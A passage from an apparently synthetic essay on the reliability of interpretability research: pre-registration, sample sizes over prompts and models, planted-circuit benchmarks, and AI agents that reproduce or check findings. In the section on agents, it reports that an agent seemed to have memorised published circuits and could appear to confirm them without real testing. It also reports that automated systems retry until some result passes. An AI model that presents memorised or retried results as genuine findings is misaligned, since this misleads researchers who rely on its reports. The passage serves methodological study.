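Pre-registration required Mahale to report the planned result, but it didn't ensure that it summarized the data well. He avoided misleading readers by publishing the unplanned breakdown next to the planned result, so a rule against unplanned analyses would have made the paper worse.

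His exclusion rule also left one metric overrepresented. The plan discarded any combination of settings for which no circuit met the size threshold. This removed only 13 of 3,960 combinations for that metric but 63 to 78% for each of the other three, so it supplied 52% of the remaining circuits instead of 25%. Mahale had seen this imbalance in a small trial and disclosed it before finalizing the plan, but it still affected the combined results.

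In his plan for the second model, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, he states in advance what would count as replication or refutation.

### Failures in print

Other studies have also reported failed predictions. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), on what goes wrong when researchers merge models, lists 14 predictions, of which seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of SAE features in Gemma and found the reverse. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines automated scoring of explanations, reports the outcome of one planned test as "not shown" and another as "not resolved".

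Seven out of 14 is much closer to the 44% in registered reports than to the 96% in ordinary psychology papers. But researchers who choose to pre-register may be unusually willing to publish failures, so we can't infer from these few papers what would happen if everyone had to pre-register.

### Running first and registering later

The most serious objection to pre-registration in interpretability is that a time stamp shows when researchers filed a plan, but not which analyses they had already run. A researcher can try hundreds of analyses of GPT-2 Small in an afternoon, pick one that worked and register it as a prediction. This is harder in psychology, where a researcher would struggle to test 1,000 people in secret before registering the study.

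Time stamps also vary in quality. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, the researchers saved each plan with a time stamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They acknowledge that these are "local records, not a third-party registry". An outside registry would make backdating a plan much harder.

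*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), on models of fluid flow, describes a stricter method. In two of its three studies, software blocked access to the final test data unless the researchers had committed the plan and left it unmodified. This protects well against an accidental look at the data but less well against cheating, because the researchers controlled both the software and the data.

Researchers would do better to predict results that nobody could have seen. They could register a claim about a model before its developer releases the weights. The wait would usually be short, but the plan would need a rule for finding the corresponding attention head in the new model. For a model that is already public, a third party could write the test prompts, keep them private and run the researchers' finished code on them once.

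### Does planning rule out exploration?

Researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it. Nobody could have written a sensible plan for studying the Golden Gate Bridge feature before the SAE learned it, and the discovery of the rotation in McCann's models also came from following up an unexpected failure.

*Preregistering NLP research* (2021) says that exploratory work doesn't need pre-registration, but that researchers should label it as exploratory and then pre-register a separate test of any hypotheses it produces. For the bridge feature, researchers could have set a pass mark in advance and then tested how often the feature was active on new texts about other bridges. A claim only that the feature exists may not need this second test.

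This answer works only if researchers are honest about which stage they are in. They also can't test a hypothesis on the same prompts they used to form it, which leaves less data for each stage, but new prompts are usually easy to produce.

### Fixing the wrong measure

A harder objection to answer is that a plan can lock in a bad measure, as McCann's trivial passes and Mahale's combined result show. Time stamps don't prevent this, and a held-out test with the same measure would repeat the mistake.

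Researchers can catch some bad measures by trying them on cases with known answers before fixing the plan. McCann made a decoy by damaging the part of the toy model that gives the brackets' nesting depth. The decoy did nearly 1,000 times worse than the real model on the output test and also failed the weight test, so those two tests can detect at least one kind of wrong explanation. Mahale could have found the problem with his combined measure by trying it on made-up circuits of two sizes, as in the example above. Reviewers who see a plan before the results, as with registered reports, can also ask whether a wrong explanation would pass the planned tests. If nobody anticipates a problem, researchers will need an unplanned analysis to find it.

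## How should scale and held-out tests be used?

Candidate gene studies had too few people. An interpretability study can have too few inputs, tasks or models. Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 Small on 100,000 indirect object prompts, but they studied one task and analysed one model in detail. Their study provides plenty of evidence about how GPT-2 Small handles these prompts, but any claim about how language models in general identify indirect objects would rest on a single model.

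### How many prompts are enough?

New prompts cost almost nothing, so researchers have little excuse for using too few. The number they need depends on how close the result is to the pass mark. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, derive a minimum. Suppose the claim is that swapping the activations of a chosen set of heads between two prompts changes the answer more than 90% of the time. If μ is the true success rate and τ is the pass mark, the average prompt provides this much information against the claim being false:

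D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − τ)]

To keep the risk of confirming a false claim at 5%, a researcher needs at least ln(20)/D prompts on average. That minimum is about 180 prompts if the true rate is 95% (D is about 0.017) and about 5,200 if it is 91%.

He and colleagues also tested every candidate set of heads on the same 100 prompts and took the scores at face value. When the pass mark was slightly higher than any set could really achieve, at least one set still passed 38% of the time. Their alternative keeps adding prompts until the evidence is strong enough. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, it confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits. About nine in ten of those confirmations took an amount of testing within the range the researchers had registered beforehand.

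Such a guarantee covers only the population of prompts that the researchers sampled. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers a similar guarantee and makes this limit explicit by treating each score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. Five thousand prompts from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates would be no evidence about a sixteenth template. They would also count as only one task in a test of whether a method of finding circuits works in general.

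### Ten out of ten

A claim about models in general has a sample size counted in models. Suppose a share p of some population of models has a mechanism, and researchers draw n models from it at random. The probability that all n have the mechanism is pⁿ. The lowest value of p that the result supports, with a one-sided 95% bound, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Held-out models that pass | Share of models the result supports |
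|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | at least 5% |
| 3 of 3 | at least 37% |
| 10 of 10 | at least 74% |
| 9 of 10 | at least 61% |
| 59 of 59 | at least 95% |

The model in which the researchers discovered the mechanism doesn't count as a held-out test, since they are reporting on it because they found something there. A typical circuit paper therefore has no held-out models. This is fine if the paper claims only that one model works in a certain way, or that such a mechanism can exist.

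The formula also assumes a random sample, which nobody has for language models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* defines a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Researchers can more easily sample a narrower population by keeping the architecture and data fixed and training again with new random seeds.

Interpretability findings can differ even between training runs of the same model. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one language model that did the same task about equally well. Depending on the run, one, two or at least three attention heads were needed to carry the answer. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) retrained a detector with three new seeds, and its finding replicated in only one of them by the criteria declared in advance. This result partly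 reflects weak tests, because at least one of the predicted effects was too small for the test to be informative.

Snapshots from a single training run don't increase the sample size. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts each training run as one unit and treats its snapshots as repeated measurements. By this rule, the 154 snapshots of each Pythia model are strong evidence about how that model develops, but they count as only one unit.

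### When ten models count as four

Results from related models also provide less evidence than independent results. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether a direction that makes one model refuse requests also works in another. They translated the direction using a linear map between the two models' activations, fitted on unlabelled prompts. Eleven models gave them 110 ordered pairs, but each model appeared in 20 of those pairs. When they accounted for this overlap by resampling models instead of pairs, their confidence intervals became two to three times wider. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the 110 pairs provided about as much information as 12 to 28 independent ones.

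When the map's training data included harmful and harmless requests, the translated direction had on average 102% of the effect of the target model's own direction, and at least 97% in every target. Random directions had almost no effect. Ten target models qualified for this test. If they were independent, ten successes out of ten would support a success rate of at least 74%. But nine of them come from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), and the tenth is a Phi model. If models in the same family always agree, the sample size is effectively four and the bound falls to 47%. The right bound is probably between the two.

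Different model families aren't fully independent either, because developers train on much of the same web text and borrow each other's designs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, so the problem may be worst among the models that are most important to study.

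A standard formula converts n related models into an equivalent number of independent ones, where r is their average correlation:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to nine language models that graded the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Models' internal mechanisms may be more or less correlated than their errors, but the formula shows why adding an unrelated model is better than adding another Llama.

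Researchers can partly check how related two models are. PhyloLM, a method that borrows from genetics, treats a prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as an allele, then calculates a genetic distance between models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared PhyloLM with another measure on 30 models and found that the two measures ranked pairs of models differently, so relying on either alone would be unwise.

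### 300 fresh networks

Researchers can get a large sample of models by studying ones that take little compute to train. Bugaud did this in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026) with Elman networks, simple recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry their internal state forward. The claim was about "input-invariant dimensions", parts of that state that don't vary with the input. Bugaud calls the procedure Predict-Intervene-Validate.

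In the prediction stage, a researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it before generating the test data, and tests it blind on new networks. Bugaud used 300 new networks. The predictor ranked a positive network above a negative one with a probability of 0.97. At the preregistered threshold, 97.8% of its positive predictions were correct, and it identified 92% of the positive networks.

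The intervention stage tests whether the mechanism causes the behaviour. Bugaud altered the networks' weights, with controls for other explanations, and all 393 operations on the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour. The validation stage tests the claim under new conditions, with the method's settings unchanged. At 12.5 times the original scale, the claim held in 160 of 160 cases. If those cases were independent, they would support a rate of at least 98%. Bugaud sensibly calculated the p-value with a distribution that allows for related results.

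Bugaud tested 15 candidate hypotheses against thresholds registered in advance, and 13 failed. The number of failures may be the most useful result, because it is a rare clue to the prior in the false discovery formula. The 13% success rate comes from one researcher working on one kind of network, but it suggests that plausible ideas about mechanisms are often wrong. Readers could not have learned this if Bugaud had reported only the two hypotheses that passed.

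Bugaud argues that the procedure applies to any claim about a population of models. The logic does, but the sample sizes are hard to match with other models. A laboratory can sample the population it wants to describe by training hundreds of Elman networks from different random seeds, but it can't do that with large language models. The successes also provide no evidence about transformers, which have a different design and usually perform many tasks at once.

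### Tests with a known answer

Held-out models show whether a finding recurs, but a finding can also recur because the method makes the same mistake in every model. To test for this, researchers need models whose mechanisms they already know. Transformers compiled from short programs have known mechanisms, but their weights look unnatural. InterpBench provides new transformers with planted circuits, trained to perform the same computations with more realistic weights.

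MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, combines a test of this kind with tests on ordinary models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose its four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. They included the last two because interpretability researchers had barely studied them. The ordinary models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the indirect object prompts right but at most 9% on any other task, so researchers who rely on it have few tasks to choose from.

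Half of the benchmark compares methods of finding circuits. For the four ordinary models, the score measures how far the circuit's faithfulness is from 100%, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is perfect. The fifth model has a planted circuit for identifying indirect objects, and its score is the probability that the method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
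|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The gradient methods here build up their estimates in several small steps, and the version that varies the inputs did best overall. Patching each connection (second row) gives exact effects and produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small, but it did worse than random scores at finding the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that they had to run it on fewer examples, and that patching connections one at a time may miss their joint effects. A researcher who had seen only the GPT-2 result would have chosen this method.

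The other half of the benchmark compares ways of locating a concept, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers swap the proposed features between two prompts and check whether the answer changes as predicted. In Gemma 2, averaged across layers, this worked 79% of the time for the directions learned by distributed alignment search, 56% for selected neurons and 48% for selected SAE features. On the other tasks, SAE features were also no better than neurons overall. No method did well at finding where models carry the one in addition, and the results for Gemma 2 were no better than chance. Distributed alignment search has an advantage in this comparison because it optimises the score that the benchmark measures. Liu and Chen found that it sometimes does this through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

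MIB keeps one test set private. Researchers upload their circuits, and the organisers score them on names and objects that don't appear in the public indirect object prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB, where three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Some of the best results came from combining several search methods, or from dropping connections whose effects changed from positive to negative when the team resampled the prompts. The second approach was among the best in most of its tests but did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.13 for an existing method. Testing only on indirect objects would not have revealed this weakness.

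The private set protects against tuning a method to particular prompts, but not against tuning it to the four tasks and four models, which are public. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) goes further by training a method on some combinations of model and task and testing it on 16 held-out combinations.

A method that finds a planted circuit may still fail on natural mechanisms, although failing to find a planted one is a serious problem. People design planted circuits to be small and separate, and also select which ones to keep. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* tried to build 30 new planted examples and kept only the eight that passed a check. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) states that its planted test assumes that few interactions matter and that the researcher's list of candidates includes the right ones. A language model with redundant, overlapping pathways may violate both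 assumptions.

Planted circuits are useful for testing the measures themselves. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared known circuits with altered versions of the same size. In one task, when the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros, the altered version got the better faithfulness score in 72% of comparisons. On unseen prompts, under a more realistic replacement, those altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the known ones. Replacing activations with ones from other prompts, as MIB does, caused far fewer errors. But errors remained when the researchers compared circuits found by four search methods in ordinary language models. In 13 to 24% of pairs, the circuit that matched the model's answers less well got the better score.

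### Can AI agents check the findings?

This testing takes time, and AI agents could do much of it. *The Story is Not the Science* gives the best evidence of this so far. Its evaluator, MechEvalAgent, reads a project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they extend to new data or models. It checked 30 projects, of which people wrote ten and AI agents produced 20. Ten of the agents' projects were replications of known work, and ten explored open questions.

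Human experts found 87 failures in these projects. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported 51 others that the experts had not reported. If all 51 are real, there were 138 failures, of which the agent found 86% and the experts 63%. Running the code was essential. Evaluators that could only read the report or the code agreed with the experts about 45% of the time on average, compared with more than 80% for the full system.

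The three experts also co-wrote the paper, and each project was assessed by only one of them. MechEvalAgent ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but AI agents produced most of the projects, so this isn't an estimate of the failure rate among published papers.

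In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had their own system reproduce 16 published papers. Human experts and another AI model judged that it ran the experiments more reliably than both Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and an earlier system for automated science. This is good evidence that an agent can follow a published method, but it doesn't show whether the 16 findings were true, because a faithful reproduction repeats any mistake in the original design.

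Agents tested on published work may already know the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. Its answers matched the published ones fairly well, but a version that received a fixed set of results and designed no experiments did about as well. The researchers found signs that Claude had memorised at least one of the circuits, and it could guess others from superficial clues. An agent that remembers the indirect object circuit could appear to confirm it without learning anything from the model.

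The published answers weren't always reliable either. Tigges and colleagues had labelled one attention head in a Pythia model as a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the label would have lost marks.

Planted circuits get around both problems. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 of them and left out the indirect-object task because of the risk of memorisation. The best agent put 79% of the 163 components into the right one of five categories. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The agents were much worse at describing in writing what each component did, and the best scored 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually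 formed reasonable hypotheses. They often failed to test them properly, though, because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run, which is worrying in systems meant to check other people's claims.

### More findings than anyone can check

The same agents can produce new findings much faster than people. Mechanist draws on a database of 13,000 studies to propose hypotheses, runs the experiments and reports the results. In one case, it identified attention heads in Pythia models that seem to track what people believe, with some supporting results from OLMo models.

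Producing more findings doesn't by itself raise the false discovery rate. If agents test ten times as many hypotheses that are equally likely to be true, in the same way, true and false findings both increase tenfold. The rate rises if the extra hypotheses are less likely to be true, or if the agents keep trying until something works. As a safeguard, a separate agent in Mechanist tests whether conclusions hold up across different methods, datasets or models. But when a result fails, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again until a result passes or the system reaches a limit on revisions. If a false idea had a 5% chance of passing each time, it would have a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The system should report the number of attempts and then test the final version on a model it has never used.

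Checking is also slow for people. Experts took an average of 2.2 hours per task to assess MechEvalAgent's projects, so a thousand such tasks would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Automated checkers will have to do most of the checking, and they are safest when people regularly test them with planted errors. Running several copies of the same model is a weak substitute for these tests, since the copies will probably miss the same errors.

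### A record that stays open

Checks help only if people can find the results. Lan and colleagues observe that many useful corrections to interpretability papers are scattered across forum posts, social media threads and private messages. They propose a shared platform for continuous review, where anyone could post a replication, a negative result or a partial result too small for a paper. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them. The platform would also record which claims depend on which experiments.

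With the mislabelled Pythia head, for example, someone could attach the 42% result to the original claim, and the platform would alert readers to any later paper that relied on the label. A public record of failures would also help researchers estimate how many claims fail, which they can't do from published successes.

Lan and colleagues compare their guidelines to MIAME, a standard for what biologists must report about experiments that measure gene activity. They warn against treating a passed checklist as proof and against trusting the system before people have tested it. Recruiting participants may be the hardest part, because a platform depends on volunteers and researchers get little credit for repeating someone else's work. Geneticists had journals that refused to publish unreplicated associations, but this proposal has no comparable way to enforce replication.

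### A re-test of 40 famous claims

Nobody seems to have tested the best-known interpretability findings together, as Border and colleagues did with 18 depression genes. The design below uses illustrative numbers to show what such a test might involve.

**Claims.** The organisers rank interpretability papers by their citations on a chosen date. They take the main claim from each of the top 40 papers that describe a mechanism in language models in general, and publish a list of the papers they skipped and why. The original researchers can correct the wording of their claim but can't veto the test. This selection would show whether famous claims hold up. Estimating the false discovery rate for the whole field would require a random sample of papers as well.

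The organisers also invent ten decoys, plausible mechanisms for which nobody has any evidence, and don't tell the testers which mechanisms are decoys. If all ten decoys fail the test, the false pass rate is probably below 26%, by the same calculation as for ten successes. More decoys would give a tighter limit.

The test uses 12 open models that were not in the original studies and come from different developers. The organisers check how related the models are and include some released after they register the plan. In each model, the testers look for the mechanism with one set of prompts and measure its effect with another. As baselines, they repeat the search on copies with random weights and on randomly chosen components, and they also run it with the simplest rival method.

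A mechanism counts as present in a model if it beats all three baselines and its effect is at least half as large as the original paper reported. It must meet both conditions under most of the analysis settings listed in advance, which makes this a small multiverse analysis. For a true success rate of 95% and a pass mark of 90%, the theoretical minimum was about 180 prompts. He and colleagues' procedure typically needed up to 20 times the minimum, so a budget of 3,600 prompts would be reasonable.

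A claim passes overall if the mechanism is present in at least 10 of the 12 models. If only half of all models had the mechanism, it would pass about 2% of the time. A threshold of 9 would be too lenient, because the claim would then pass about 7% of the time.

**Power.** The testers will sometimes miss a mechanism that is there. They can estimate how often by running the same search on planted circuits, although natural circuits may be harder to find. Even a small miss rate matters:

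| Models that have the mechanism | Claim passes if the search never misses | Claim passes if it misses one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 59% |
| 80% | 56% | 30% |
| 70% | 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% |

Before the test, the original researchers state what share of models they expect to have their mechanism. Suppose they say 90% for ten claims, 80% for 20 and 70% for the other ten. If they are all right and the search misses one in ten, the expected number of passes is:

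10 × 0.59 + 20 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.12 ≈ 13

If only 13 of 40 famous findings replicated, all 40 could therefore still be true. If they were, anything from about 8 to 19 replications would be unsurprising, and the real range would be wider because all the claims share the same 12 models. Three replications, well below that range, would be bad news for the field. Border and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment for statistical power.

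An expected score of 13 out of 40 is too low for a test meant to settle arguments about individual claims. With 24 unrelated models and a pass mark of 17, a mechanism present in 80% of models would pass 65% of the time instead of 30%, even with the same miss rate. If the organisers can't find that many unrelated models, a better search for the mechanism would also help. With 12 models and no misses, it would pass 56% of the time.

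Testing the 50 claims and decoys in 12 models would require 600 searches. AI agents could run these, since the agents can't have memorised unpublished results. People could then check a random tenth of the searches, which would take about 130 hours at 2.2 hours each. The organisers should publish the result for every model, because a mechanism found in nine of the 12 would fail the overall test but still be worth knowing about.
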